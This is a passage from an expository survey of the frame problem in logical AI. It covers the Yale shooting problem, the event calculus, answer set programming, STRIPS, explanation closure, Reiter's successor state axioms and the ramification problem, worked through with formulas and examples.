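We get the other model by working backwards from the end. If we first assume that the shot is normal, Fred survives it. By the third premise, a loaded gun would have made the shot abnormal, so the gun is not loaded in S₂. But it was loaded in S₁, so the wait must have unloaded it, which makes the wait abnormal.

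Neither model can lose its abnormality without gaining the other's. If the wait is normal, the gun is loaded in S₂ and the shot is abnormal, whereas a normal shot requires an unloaded gun in S₂, which makes the wait abnormal. Only the expected model has Ab(Alive, Shoot, S₂), and only the other has Ab(Loaded, Wait, S₁). Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both models are minimal. Counting abnormalities would not favor either model, since each has one that the other lacks.

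A conclusion follows only if it is true in all minimal models, so Fred's death does not follow. The only things the circumscribed premises entail about S₃ are statements like "Fred is alive or dead."

Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result in Reiter's logic, using a default that any case is normal if it is consistent to assume so. They also obtained it in McDermott's non-monotonic logic and with a different way of representing time. The result surprised them because the usual examples with several extensions, such as the Nixon example, have two default rules that contradict each other, while this one has only one default rule. The conflict arises because assuming that one event was normal makes it possible to prove that another was not.

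### Preferring later changes

In the expected model the first abnormality occurs at the shot, while in the other model it occurs earlier, during the wait. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, a method called *chronological minimization*. This keeps only the expected model, in which Fred dies.

Hanks and McDermott saw that this criterion would not suit every case. They noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Also in 1986, Henry Kautz gave a more damaging example, in which someone parks a car and later finds it gone.

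This case can be compared with the shooting if the owner parks the car and then waits twice, so that the car is in the car park in S₁ and missing in S₃. At least one of the waits must be abnormal. Plain minimization gives two minimal models, one in which the car disappears during the first wait and one in which it disappears during the second. It follows that the car disappeared during one of the waits, which is all the owner is entitled to conclude. Chronological minimization discards the model with the earlier disappearance, which implies that the car was still there until the second wait. If the owner waits for ten hours, one hour at a time, this method places the theft in the tenth hour, although there is no evidence for that.

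Plain minimization gives the right answer about the car but not the gun, and chronological minimization does the reverse. The gun calls for *prediction*, reasoning forwards from what is true now, while the car calls for *explanation*, inferring something about the past from an observation. Working strictly forwards in time makes no allowance for explanation. In a 1998 exchange with Shanahan, Patrick Hayes gave the example of a hot cup of coffee in an empty house, from which anyone would infer that somebody had been there recently. He was responding to the suggestion that the unloaded gun was a problem because it violated the principle that actions cannot affect the past. Hayes replied that the principle applies to simulating a world step by step, but that people constantly revise their *beliefs* about the past when they learn something new.

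### Minimizing events before applying persistence

A better repair, used in the event calculus, is to work out what happened and what each event can do before applying the persistence assumption. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986 for logic programming and databases. The version here, from Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained*, uses points of time where the situation calculus uses situations.

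Happens(a, t) means that action a occurs at time t. Initiates(a, f, t) means that a fluent f starts to hold after a occurs at t, and Terminates(a, f, t) means that f ceases to hold. HoldsAt(f, t) means that f is true at t. Two of the general axioms are

HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(a, t₁) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)
Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ↔ ∃a ∃t [ Happens(a, t) ∧ t₁ < t < t₂ ∧ Terminates(a, f, t) ]

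The arrow ← means "if" and ↔ means "if and only if". A fluent is true at a time if some earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it. Another axiom covers fluents that hold from the start. These axioms are the persistence assumption, with no reference to abnormality.

For the shooting, Shanahan replaces the wait with a sneeze. The effects are

Initiates(Load, Loaded, t)
Initiates(Shoot, Dead, t) ← HoldsAt(Loaded, t)
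Terminates(Shoot, Alive, t) ← HoldsAt(Loaded, t)

and the events are Load at T₁, Sneeze at T₂ and Shoot at T₃. Fred should be dead at a later time T₄. This does not follow yet, because nothing excludes a sneeze that unloads the gun, or another event that nobody mentioned.

Shanahan excludes these with two separate circumscriptions. One takes only the formulas about effects and minimizes Initiates and Terminates, which amounts to assuming that actions have no unexpected effects. It yields

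Terminates(a, f, t) ↔ a = Shoot ∧ f = Alive ∧ HoldsAt(Loaded, t)

The other takes only the list of events and minimizes Happens, which amounts to assuming that no unexpected events occur. The general axioms are added only after this, along with premises that different names refer to different actions and fluents. Loading initiates Loaded at T₁, and the only event between T₁ and T₃ is a sneeze, which terminates nothing, so the gun is loaded at T₃ and Fred is dead at T₄.

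The earlier version allowed a model in which the gun became unloaded during the wait, because this abnormality replaced another by making the shot normal. That exchange is impossible here, because the circumscription that minimizes effects leaves out the persistence axioms and compares only models that agree on which fluents hold at which times. Unloading the gun to save Fred therefore does not reduce the effects being minimized.

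In the stolen car example, if parking is the only event on the list, the calculus entails that the car is still there, which contradicts the observation that it has gone. One then has to look for a missing event that would explain the observation, which Shanahan calls abduction. If stealing terminates the car's being parked, a theft at any time between parking and the owner's return would explain it. If one adds only that a theft happened at some time in that interval, minimizing Happens leaves models for every such time and prefers none of them, so the owner can conclude that somebody stole the car but not when. Because the calculus can't generate new kinds of event, someone must already have thought of theft (or towing) as a possibility.

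Sometimes a fluent should stop persisting without taking a definite new value. Shanahan's example is the "Russian turkey shoot", in which someone spins the gun's chamber after loading it. The predicate Releases exempts a fluent from persistence. With Releases(Spin, Loaded, t), the gun is loaded in some models and unloaded in others when the trigger is pulled, so neither Fred's death nor his survival follows. Shanahan calls this representation somewhat flawed because it leaves the fluent unconstrained after the spin, so the gun could switch between loaded and unloaded many times before the shot.

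For most of his examples, circumscribing the effects and events just replaces "if" with "if and only if", as in the formula for Terminates above. He therefore compares this to Reiter's later solution, successor state axioms, which needs no non-monotonic logic.

### The frame default in logic programming

The shooting problem also damaged the reputation of Reiter's frame default, although nobody had tested that default. Lifschitz points out that when Hanks and McDermott translated their example into default logic, they kept McCarthy's abnormality predicate and made normality the default. They did not use the frame default, which has no such predicate.

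Using the frame default as it stands would not have been enough, though. Suppose the effect of shooting is an ordinary implication that if the gun is loaded in S₂, Fred is not alive in S₃. Consider a candidate set of beliefs in which Fred stays alive throughout. By the implication, the gun is not loaded in S₂, which contradicts the M-condition of the default that would keep it loaded. That default therefore does not apply, the default that keeps Fred alive does, and the result is the candidate set itself. There is again a second extension, in which the gun is unloaded, because the implication also allows an inference backward from Fred's survival to the state of the gun.

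Logic programming removes that step. Programs in languages such as Prolog consist of rules that run only from conditions to a conclusion. Prolog also has "negation as failure", which treats a statement as false if an attempt to prove it fails. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux showed that Prolog rules with this negation correspond to Reiter's defaults. According to Lifschitz, this means partial implementations of default logic already existed when Reiter published it in 1980, but nobody had thought to use Prolog this way.

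Answer set programming, which grew out of this discovery, has two kinds of negation. ¬p means that p is false, and *not* p means that the program has no way to derive p. An *answer set* is the counterpart of an extension. In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room, Bob is outside, and Bob enters. The effect of entering, and the frame default for people inside and outside, become three rules:

In₁(x) ← Enter(x)
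In₁(x) ← In₀(x), not ¬In₁(x)
¬In₁(x) ← ¬In₀(x), not In₁(x)

The subscripts mark the times before and after the action. Anyone who was in the room is still in it, and anyone who was outside is still outside, unless the program can derive otherwise. Given the facts about Alice and Bob, the solver clingo returns one answer set, in which both are in the room afterwards.

The same method handles the shooting. The rules that matter are

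Loaded₂ ← Loaded₁, not ¬Loaded₂
Alive₃ ← Alive₂, not ¬Alive₃
¬Alive₃ ← Loaded₂

To block the rule that keeps the gun loaded, the program would have to derive ¬Loaded₂. Only the inertia rule for unloaded guns could derive this, and it does not apply because the gun is loaded at time 1. So the gun is still loaded at time 2, Fred is not alive at time 3, and the inertia rule for Alive does not apply. The program has a single answer set, in which Fred dies.

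For longer sequences of actions, time becomes an argument of the rule. For people in rooms, the inertia rule is

Holds(In(x), t₁) ← Next(t, t₁), Holds(In(x), t), not ¬Holds(In(x), t₁)

where Next(t, t₁) means that t₁ is the instant after t. Other fluents can take the place of In(x). By 2001 a rule of this form was part of the RCS Advisor, a program concerning the Reaction Control System that manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in orbit. It checked whether the crew could still manoeuvre when several parts of the system had failed. In its version of the rule, the persisting fluent is the value of a signal on a wire. The designers preferred the frame default to the alternatives partly because flipping a switch in such a system has many indirect effects.

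There is also a way to write inertia without ¬. *First-Order Stable Model Semantics with Intensional Functions* (2023) uses a choice rule, which allows the program to assert a conclusion or leave it out:

{Loc(b, t+1, l)} ← Loc(b, t, l)

If block b is at location l at time t, the program may assert that it is still there at t+1. Another rule gives a block's new location after a move, and a constraint requires every block to have exactly one location at each time. If nothing moves the block, the program can satisfy the constraint only by asserting the old location. If something moves it elsewhere, asserting the old location would give the block two locations, so the program cannot assert it.

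### What the shooting problem showed about logic

Hanks and McDermott concluded that the non-monotonic logics they had studied were inherently incapable of representing this kind of reasoning. They knew of Shoham's proposal and of an early version of circumscription by Lifschitz that could give priority to earlier times, but neither changed their minds. Circumscription had been attractive because one simple, general addition to logic was supposed to minimize the right things. They argued that if somebody has to find a special criterion for each kind of problem, then the criterion is the real theory of reasoning, and the circumscription axioms are "hopefully harmless decorations" on it.

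The claim about inherent incapacity was too strong, since the event calculus handles the shooting with circumscription and the answer set program is in effect a default theory of Reiter's kind. Their point about the criterion has held up better. The successful versions all add something about causation to the instruction to minimize abnormality. The event calculus separates effects from persistence, and logic programming gives its rules a direction. Designers chose both because of what people already know about guns and cars.

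Hayes, who had named the frame problem with McCarthy, had a different complaint. In the exchange with Shanahan, he said that he had never been very impressed by the shooting problem because the supposedly absurd model was perfectly reasonable. The axioms contain no information about waiting, so they allow that waiting might unload guns. If people saw someone take a loaded gun behind a curtain for a while, then pull the trigger with no result, they would conclude that somebody had unloaded it there. Shanahan answered that the scenario is just a test. Any solution to the frame problem should handle it, and several early ones couldn't.

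Shanahan seems right about this. The aim was to let people leave non-effects unstated, and if an action with no stated effects could do anything, they would have to write frame axioms again. Hayes's curtain also differs, because in that case someone has observed that the gun did not fire. If we add the observation that Fred is alive at time 3 to the answer set program, it has no consistent answer set, since its rules also yield that he is not alive. To explain his survival, the program would need a possible event that unloads the gun, just as the owner of the car needed a possible theft.

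Hayes's other example, which is harder to answer, is a gun that fires only if its wick is freshly soaked in acetone, so it becomes useless if one waits too long. This gun fits all the usual axioms about loading and shooting. People are confident that an ordinary gun stays loaded because they know that bullets are solid, sit inside metal and don't evaporate. None of this is in the axioms. Hayes thought that axioms with so little detail could give intuitive results only in very restricted domains. Given the acetone gun and the usual axioms, both the event calculus and the answer set program wrongly predict that Fred dies, because nobody listed the drying of the wick as an effect of waiting.

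The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". That is compatible with Hayes's example, because these methods derive the non-effects from a given list of effects. No choice of logic can settle whether that list is complete, since that depends on how guns work.

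## Declaring the list of effects complete

The methods of the previous section take a list of effects and use a non-monotonic logic to infer that nothing else changes. Another approach is to declare the list complete and treat everything missing from it as unchanged. The planning program STRIPS did this in 1971 by copying facts from one state to the next. Twenty years later, Reiter did it in ordinary first-order logic, with one axiom for each fluent.

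### Copying the facts an action does not mention

STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, made plans for a mobile robot. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented its design as a way round the frame problem. An earlier system by Cordell Green had used theorem proving to find whole sequences of actions, and they thought the frame problem had kept it from solving nontrivial problems. STRIPS uses a theorem prover only for questions about a single state, such as whether an action is possible there or whether the state satisfies the goal. A separate procedure moves from one state to the next.

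A state in STRIPS is a set of formulas without situation arguments. An action has a precondition, a *delete list* and an *add list*. To apply the action, the program removes the formulas on the delete list, adds those on the add list, and copies all the others. For a block x that is on the table, the action of moving it to location l could look like this:

Precondition: At(x, Table), Clear(top(x)), Clear(l)
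Delete list: At(x, Table), Clear(l)
Add list: At(x, l)

Moving block A to the shelf changes the state as follows:

| Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|
| At(A, Table) | At(A, Shelf) |
| At(B, Table) | At(B, Table) |
| Color(A, Red) | Color(A, Red) |
| Clear(top(A)) | Clear(top(A)) |
| Clear(Shelf) | |

A is still red because the program copied that formula. Nobody had to write that moving a block doesn't change its colour, and the description of the move would stay the same if the state contained ten thousand more facts about the building.

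Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, traced a slightly longer case, in which a robot fetches a box from the next room. The initial state has six formulas. Going through the door replaces the formula for the robot's room, and pushing the box back replaces the formulas for the robot's room and the box's room. The program copies the rest, including the formulas about which doors connect which rooms. The program finds this plan by working backwards from the goal. It looks for an action whose add list can include the box being in the right room, and finds pushing a box through a door. That action has the precondition that the robot is in the same room as the box, so this becomes the next goal, and going through the door achieves it.

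Copying is safe only if the delete list is complete, and Fikes and Nilsson noticed that the person writing it cannot always name everything that belongs on it. For example, the program may derive from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and store this as a formula. If the robot then pushes one box away, the delete list covers the box's old position but not the derived formula. Fikes and Nilsson therefore made some predicates, such as position, primitive. Delete lists need to cover only these, and the program stores every other formula together with the primitive formulas it depends on. Before using a derived formula, the program checks that those primitive formulas are all still in the state.

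The drawback McCarthy named is that each formula is about a single situation. It can express that A is red, but not that A has the same colour as before the move. The goal also cannot be to put every block back where it was, unless someone first writes out where each block was. The copying also takes place outside the logic, so no set of premises entails that A is still red.

In *The Frame Problem Today* McCarthy showed how to get a similar effect inside the logic by treating a situation as a state vector. Using his function a(var, val, ξ), which assigns a value to a variable, he wrote the effect of painting as

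result(paint(x, c), s) = a(color(x), c, s)

The situation after painting x is the old situation with a new value for the colour of x. The general axioms for assignment guarantee that every other variable keeps its value. Formulas can still compare situations, but McCarthy's objection to frames also applies here, because anyone who introduces a fluent has to classify it as one of these variables or as something that depends on them.

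### Listing what could have caused a change

Andrew Haas proposed another method in 1987, which Schubert developed further in 1990. A frame axiom starts from an action and states that it does not change some fluent. Haas started from the change and listed the actions that could have caused it. Schubert named such formulas *explanation closure axioms*, because each one gives a complete set of possible explanations for one type of change. For a robot that can hold objects, one of them is

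holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, result(a, s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)

If the robot was holding x before an action and isn't holding it afterwards, the action was putting x down or dropping it.

Suppose the robot is holding an object B and walks across the room. To prove that it still holds B, we assume that it doesn't. The closure axiom then implies that the walk was either putting B down or dropping it. Other axioms state that walking, putting down and dropping are different actions, so the assumption is false. This single closure axiom replaces the separate frame axioms for walking, painting and every other action that doesn't affect *holding*.

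These axioms are usually short, because few actions change any given fluent. Schubert argued that adding them lengthens a theory only by a constant factor, since it roughly amounts to changing "if" to "if and only if" in statements such as "an object changes colour if someone paints or dyes it". He called the argument intuitive and empirical, because it depends on the form that effect axioms naturally take.

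Schubert also saw an advantage in not requiring a closure axiom to be the exact converse of an effect axiom. Suppose that dropping a fragile object breaks it, and that nobody knows whether a certain cup is fragile. The closure axiom could state that only dropped objects break, without stating that only fragile ones do. The axioms then don't imply either that the cup breaks when the robot drops it or that it survives. He pointed out that methods that minimize change would infer, without justification, that the cup survives and therefore isn't fragile.

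Schubert's "next-to" problem makes the same point about position. A robot that goes up to one of two adjacent windows may or may not end up next to the other. If it starts away from both, a persistence assumption implies that it is still not next to the second. Schubert suggested that anyone tempted by this default should imagine a sniper across the street who can see in through the second window. His closure axiom states only that if a robot comes to be next to an object, it has gone up to something not remote from that object. The axiom leaves undecided whether the robot is next to the second window, but it rules out the robot having come to be next to objects on the far side of the building.

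Schubert argued that a program needs the knowledge in such axioms to understand stories, regardless of the frame problem. People can explain familiar changes almost at once. If the grass is wet, it probably rained, or the sprinkler was on, or dew formed, or snow melted. He conceded that the standard explanations sometimes fail in real life and limited his claims to predictable worlds without "booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes".

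With this limitation Schubert could also justify STRIPS. He called its method the "sleeping dog" strategy, because it updates the fluents on an action's lists and leaves the others alone. A program can find out whether a robot is holding something after a long plan by looking up the most recent step at which it recorded the answer. For a robot that picks up, puts down, drops, paints and dyes objects, Schubert proved that this lookup gives exactly the conclusions about *holding* that follow from the closure axioms, if the program has checked the preconditions of the plan's steps. So the copying in STRIPS can be a correct method of deduction, although it looked like a shortcut outside logic.

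### One axiom for each fluent

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, put everything that can happen to a fluent into one formula. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* credits the ideas behind this formula to Haas, Schubert and Edwin Pednault. Pednault had worked out how to generate frame axioms systematically from effect axioms.

Reiter wrote do(a, s) for result(a, s). For a fluent F, let γ⁺ be a formula that collects all the conditions under which doing a in s makes F true, and let γ⁻ collect all those under which it makes F false. All the effect axioms for F then reduce to two:

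γ⁺ → F(do(a, s))
γ⁻ → ¬F(do(a, s))

The *completeness assumption* is that F changes in no other way:

¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺
F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻

These are two explanation closure axioms, one for F becoming true and one for F becoming false. Together with the effect axioms, they entail the *successor state axiom* for F:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺ ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻)

F is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or F was already true and the action doesn't make it false.

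To prove this from right to left, suppose first that γ⁺ is true. Then the first effect axiom implies that F is true after the action. Now suppose that F was true in s and γ⁻ is false. If F were false afterwards, it would have changed from true to false, and the completeness assumption would make γ⁻ true. So F must still be true.

In the other direction, suppose F is true after the action. If F was false before, the completeness assumption implies that γ⁺ holds. If F was true before, γ⁻ must be false, because otherwise the second effect axiom would make F false afterwards.

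In the blocks example, let color(x, c, s) mean that block x has colour c in situation s. The only action that affects colour is painting. Painting x the colour c makes this fluent true, and painting x any other colour makes it false:

γ⁺: a = paint(x, c)
γ⁻: ∃d [ a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c ]

The successor state axiom is therefore

color(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ ( color(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d [ a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c ] )

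Suppose A is red in S₀ and the robot moves it to the shelf. Put A for x, Red for c, S₀ for s and move(A, Shelf) for a. Moving is not painting, so a = paint(A, Red) is false, and so is the formula beginning with ∃d. What remains is

color(A, Red, do(move(A, Shelf), S₀)) ↔ color(A, Red, S₀)

The right side is a premise, so A is still red after the move. This proof uses only classical logic, and none of its axioms refers to both moving and colour.

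The proof depends on the premise that moving and painting are different actions. Without it, move(A, Shelf) and paint(A, Green) could be two names for one action, and the block could again turn green when the robot moved it. Every theory of this kind therefore includes *unique-names axioms*, which state that actions with different names are different, and that two actions with the same name are the same only if they have the same arguments.

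### Counting the axioms again

Reiter's method moves the conditions for performing an action out of the effect axioms and into a *precondition axiom*. For moving a block it is

Poss(move(x, l), s) ↔ clear(top(x), s) ∧ clear(l, s) ∧ ¬tooheavy(x)

where Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in s. A full theory, which Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, describes in detail, has one precondition axiom for each action and one successor state axiom for each fluent. To these it adds the unique-names axioms, a description of the initial situation, and a few general axioms about situations.

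With 200 fluents and 100 actions that each affect two of them, this approach requires 100 precondition axioms and 200 successor state axioms, instead of at least 19,800 frame axioms. The actions have 200 effects in all, so each successor state axiom mentions one effect on average.

The unique-names axioms are numerous, but a program can write all of them from a list of names. A hundred actions form 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs an axiom. Another 100 axioms cover actions with the same name. Numbering the actions removes the need for an axiom per pair, as it does with fluents.

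Extending the theory also takes less work than with frame axioms. A new action that affects two fluents requires one precondition axiom, changes to two successor state axioms, and the unique-names axioms for the new name. It no longer requires 198 statements about the fluents it does not change.

Hofmann adds that axioms of this form cannot introduce a contradiction. If the description of the initial situation is consistent with the unique-names axioms, the whole theory is consistent, provided that every fluent with a value other than true or false gets exactly one value. This is because each successor state axiom defines the next situation in terms of the present one. But axioms of this form can hide a mistake. If someone writes conditions under which an action makes F both true and false, the two effect axioms contradict each other, whereas the successor state axiom makes F true.

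### Turning later questions into questions about the start

A successor state axiom is an equivalence whose left side describes the situation after an action and whose right side describes the situation before it. A program can therefore replace the left side with the right. Repeating this replacement, a procedure called *regression*, can turn any question about the result of a sequence of actions into a question about the initial situation, S₀.

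Take the plan of painting A blue and then moving it to the shelf:

S₁ = do(paint(A, Blue), S₀)
S₂ = do(move(A, Shelf), S₁)

To check whether A is blue in S₂, the program replaces color(A, Blue, S₂) with the right side of the colour axiom. Since moving is not painting, this reduces to color(A, Blue, S₁). The program then applies the axiom again, with paint(A, Blue) as the action. The condition γ⁺ becomes paint(A, Blue) = paint(A, Blue), which is true, so the answer is yes whatever colour A was in S₀.

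Neither action paints B, so to determine whether B is red in S₂, the program has to establish color(B, Red, S₀). The premises don't specify B's colour in S₀, so the program is correct not to be able to answer.

The program must also check that the robot can carry out the plan. The robot can move A in S₁ only if the top of A is clear after the painting. If the successor state axiom for *clear* mentions only moves, this follows from the premise that the top of A is clear in S₀. The axiom then rules out the model in which the robot leaves its brush on the block.

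Reiter proved that regression is sound and complete, so it gives the right answer to every question of this kind that the axioms settle. However, it can require a lot of computation. In the colour axiom, γ⁺ and γ⁻ mention only the action, so each step replaces one fluent with at most one other. But in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors*, an object breaks if a bomb explodes next to it. Whether a vase is broken after an explosion therefore depends on two fluents, whether it was broken before and whether it was next to the bomb. If every step turned one fluent into two, a question about the situation after 20 actions could become a formula with over a million fluents. Hofmann notes that when no γ⁺ or γ⁻ depends on the situation, the complexity of regression is at most linear.

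Even linear time is a problem for a robot that has performed thousands of actions, because it has to go back through all of them to answer each question. The inferential frame problem therefore remains, even though the representational problem has a solution. The alternative is *progression*. After each action, the program updates its description of the world and treats the present situation as the initial one, much as STRIPS does. In general, a complete update requires second-order logic, but first-order logic is enough in special cases, for instance when an action's effects depend only on its arguments.

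### Learning of a new cause

The completeness assumption holds only for the causes someone has listed. Suppose the designer of the blocks world learns about the pot of blue paint. A new effect axiom stating that a block moved into the pot turns blue would contradict the successor state axiom for colour, by which a red block stays red during any move. The designer has to extend γ⁺ and γ⁻:

γ⁺: a = paint(x, c) ∨ [ a = move(x, Pot) ∧ c = Blue ]
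γ⁻: ∃d [ a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c ] ∨ [ a = move(x, Pot) ∧ c ≠ Blue ]

This is better than searching for an old frame axiom, because everything about colour is in one place. But the designer still has to revise what they wrote before, which McCarthy had hoped to avoid.

The designer can maintain only the effect axioms and have a program regenerate the closure axioms whenever the list changes. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) does this with circumscription. The designer can then add effects one at a time, but a new effect can remove an old conclusion, so the system as a whole is non-monotonic even though each set of axioms it generates belongs to classical logic. The paper argues that the distinction between monotonic and non-monotonic solutions is less sharp than others had claimed. This seems right, because somebody has to decide that the list of effects is complete, and that decision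 goes beyond what the effect axioms entail.

People who verify computer programs make the same kind of declaration, but they can check it. In specification languages such as Dafny, a *modifies clause* lists the existing objects that a procedure may change, so anyone reasoning about a call to the procedure may assume that all the others stay the same. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, has a *frame rule* for this purpose. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P must describe all the memory that C uses. P ∗ R means that P and R are true of separate parts of memory. The rule lets one infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R} from {P} C {Q}, as long as C does not assign to any variable in R. Any fact R about the rest of memory therefore still holds, and nobody has to prove it again. A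 verifier rejects a procedure that changes an object missing from its modifies clause. It can check these declarations because it has the text of the program, but there is no such text for what happens in the world when a robot moves a block.

### Why the solution works only sometimes

The subtitle of Reiter's paper begins "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". It says "sometimes" because a successor state axiom requires an exact condition for every change. In some domains, nobody can state that condition, or the effect axioms leave out part of it.

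Some actions have no determinate effect. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of shutting down a computer, which may leave it on or off. A successor state axiom has to determine whether the computer is on or off from the action and the situation before it. Explanation closure is more flexible because one can state that only a shutdown turns the computer off, without stating when a shutdown succeeds. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, a later paper by Schubert, describes Reiter's method as an elegant extension of explanation closure that focuses on particular cases.

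Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues add that whether an action is deterministic can depend on who describes it. For an expert who knows exactly which conditions leave the computer on, the action is deterministic, with effects that depend on the situation.

*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors* proposes a way to keep Reiter's axioms when even an expert cannot predict an action's outcome. If a robot tries to move 0.7 metres and actually moves 0.8, the paper represents this as the action advance(0.7, 0.8). Each action has one definite result, so position can have an ordinary successor state axiom. The uncertainty is now about which action took place. The robot chooses only the first number, and a conclusion about the attempt follows if it is true for every possible value of the second. The designer still has to specify which distances are possible.

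Successor state axioms can also become very long. Plaisted (2020), in *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting*, points out that Reiter's form is concise only if few actions affect a fluent, and that thousands or millions could. For example, almost everything a robot does changes its battery charge, so the axiom for the charge would have to cover almost every action. These are all real effects that someone would have to state in any case, so the frame problem has not returned. But they are now all in a single formula, which anyone who adds another such action must edit.

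Plaisted's other complaint is about automatic theorem provers. Many of these programs first break the axioms into *clauses*, which are statements joined by "or". They also need an axiom that every action is one of those listed, which is huge if there are many actions. Even a successor state axiom with only one action that makes the fluent true and one that makes it false becomes four clauses. These mix equations between actions with statements about fluents, which many provers handle badly.

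The list of actions, like the list of effects, has to be complete. Brachman and Levesque write that one limitation of the basic situation calculus is that it allows no hidden actions or unnamed events. So if theft is not a listed action, a stolen car contradicts the theory, as it does in the event calculus.

Finally, the basic method does not allow *state constraints*, which are laws that hold in every situation, such as the law that no object is in two places at once. These laws can imply effects that nobody listed. Suppose the only effect axiom for location states that a block is at l after the robot moves it to l. When the robot moves A from the table to the shelf, the constraint implies that A is no longer on the table. But this effect is not listed, so a successor state axiom built from the listed effects implies that A is still there. A is then in two places, which contradicts the constraint.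 The designer can repair this axiom by adding to γ⁻ the condition that the robot moves the block somewhere else. In general, the designer must first work out which effects the constraints imply.

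## Indirect effects and unstated preconditions

After a block moved from the table to the shelf, a system could represent it as being in both places, because the designer had listed one effect of the move but omitted another that a state constraint implied. The designer can fix this by adding the missing effect. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes a case where this is much harder. Toggling a switch directly changes only the switch's position, but a light then goes out. A person in the dark room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, the set implodes, and the implosion sets off the fire alarm.

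The *ramification problem* is how to derive an action's indirect effects without listing each one. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed. Both remain even with a concise way to state non-effects, because the methods described so far take the effects and preconditions as given.

A chain of indirect effects also has to end at some point. Thielscher informally suggests that one step from a situation to the next should cover everything that happens until someone could act again. If a bystander has time to catch the chair, the broken television belongs to a later step.

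### A lamp with two switches

Thielscher's main example is a circuit with a battery, two switches and a lamp. Let sw₁ mean that switch 1 is closed, sw₂ that switch 2 is closed, and light that the lamp is lit. The lamp is lit exactly when both switches are closed, which gives the state constraint

sw₁ ∧ sw₂ ↔ light

At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the lamp is off. Someone closes switch 1. The only listed effect is that switch 1 is now closed, but anyone would expect the lamp to come on.

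If everything else keeps its value, the lamp stays off while both switches are closed, which violates the constraint. So at least one other fluent must change. An obvious proposal is to change as little as possible. Marianne Winslett made this precise in 1988, and *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) restates her definition. A next state is acceptable if it satisfies the constraint and the action's direct effects, and no other such state changes a smaller set of fluents. As with circumscription, "smaller" means that one set is contained in the other.

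There are four states in which switch 1 is closed:

| Switch 2 | Lamp | Satisfies the constraint? | Changes besides switch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Off | No | None |
| Closed | On | Yes | Lamp |
| Open | Off | Yes | Switch 2 |
| Open | On | No | Switch 2 and lamp |

Only the two middle rows satisfy the constraint, and neither one's set of changes contains the other's, so both states are acceptable. The lamp comes on in one, but in the other, closing switch 1 has made switch 2 jump open. So it does not follow that the lamp comes on, just as Fred's death did not follow in the shooting problem.

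The trouble comes from a formula that the constraint entails:

sw₁ ∧ ¬light → ¬sw₂

This formula is true, and it lets someone who finds switch 1 closed and the lamp off infer that switch 2 is open. But the lamp's being off doesn't open the switch. The constraint supports inference in every direction, whereas causation in the circuit runs only from the switches to the lamp. McCain and Turner (1997) also argue, in *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, that a state constraint rules out some states but gives no information about causes.

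In an early repair from 1990, Lifschitz sorted the fluents into two groups, with the switches "in the frame" and the lamp outside it, so that only the switches had to stay as they were. This works for the simple circuit, but Thielscher describes another in which closing switch 1 activates a relay that opens switch 2, so the lamp never comes on. That result was absurd for the simple circuit but is correct here, although the lamp still depends on the two switches in the same way. Switch 2 doesn't fit either group because people can set it directly and it can also change as a side effect. Shanahan similarly recommends state constraints mainly for cases where the fluents divide clearly into primitive and derived ones.

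### Rules with a direction

In the mid-1990s several researchers concluded that the axioms had to represent causation explicitly. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, added a predicate to the situation calculus. Caused(p, v, s) means that something unspecified causes p to have the truth value v in situation s. With this predicate, one can write that a switch being up causes a lamp to be on. Lin also applied it to a suitcase that is open if both of its latches are up. Peter Grünwald later asked whether the mere fact that the latches are up causes the suitcase to be open. The question is reasonable because people would more naturally name an event as the cause, such as somebody lifting the second latch.

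McCain and Turner started from the usual definition of an indirect effect, as a change that the performance of an action *implies*, and replaced "implies" with "causes". They write a causal law as a one-way rule φ ⇒ ψ. It allows one to derive ψ from φ, but not ¬φ from ¬ψ. Their own lamp is on when its two switches are in the same position. For Thielscher's lamp, the rules would be

sw₁ ∧ sw₂ ⇒ light
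¬sw₁ ⇒ ¬light
¬sw₂ ⇒ ¬light

The test for a possible next state starts with the facts in that state that were already true before the action, and adds the action's direct effects. The state passes if the facts that follow from these by logic and the causal rules are exactly the facts it contains. So every fact in the new state must either have persisted or have a cause.

In the state where both switches are closed and the lamp is on, the only fact carried over is that switch 2 is closed. The direct effect is that switch 1 is closed, and the first rule then implies that the lamp is on. All three facts are accounted for, so the state passes. In the state where switch 2 has opened, the only fact carried over is that the lamp is off. Together with the direct effect that switch 1 is closed, this doesn't imply that switch 2 is open, because no rule has a switch in its conclusion, so the state fails.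 The two states that violate the constraint also fail, so it follows that the lamp comes on.

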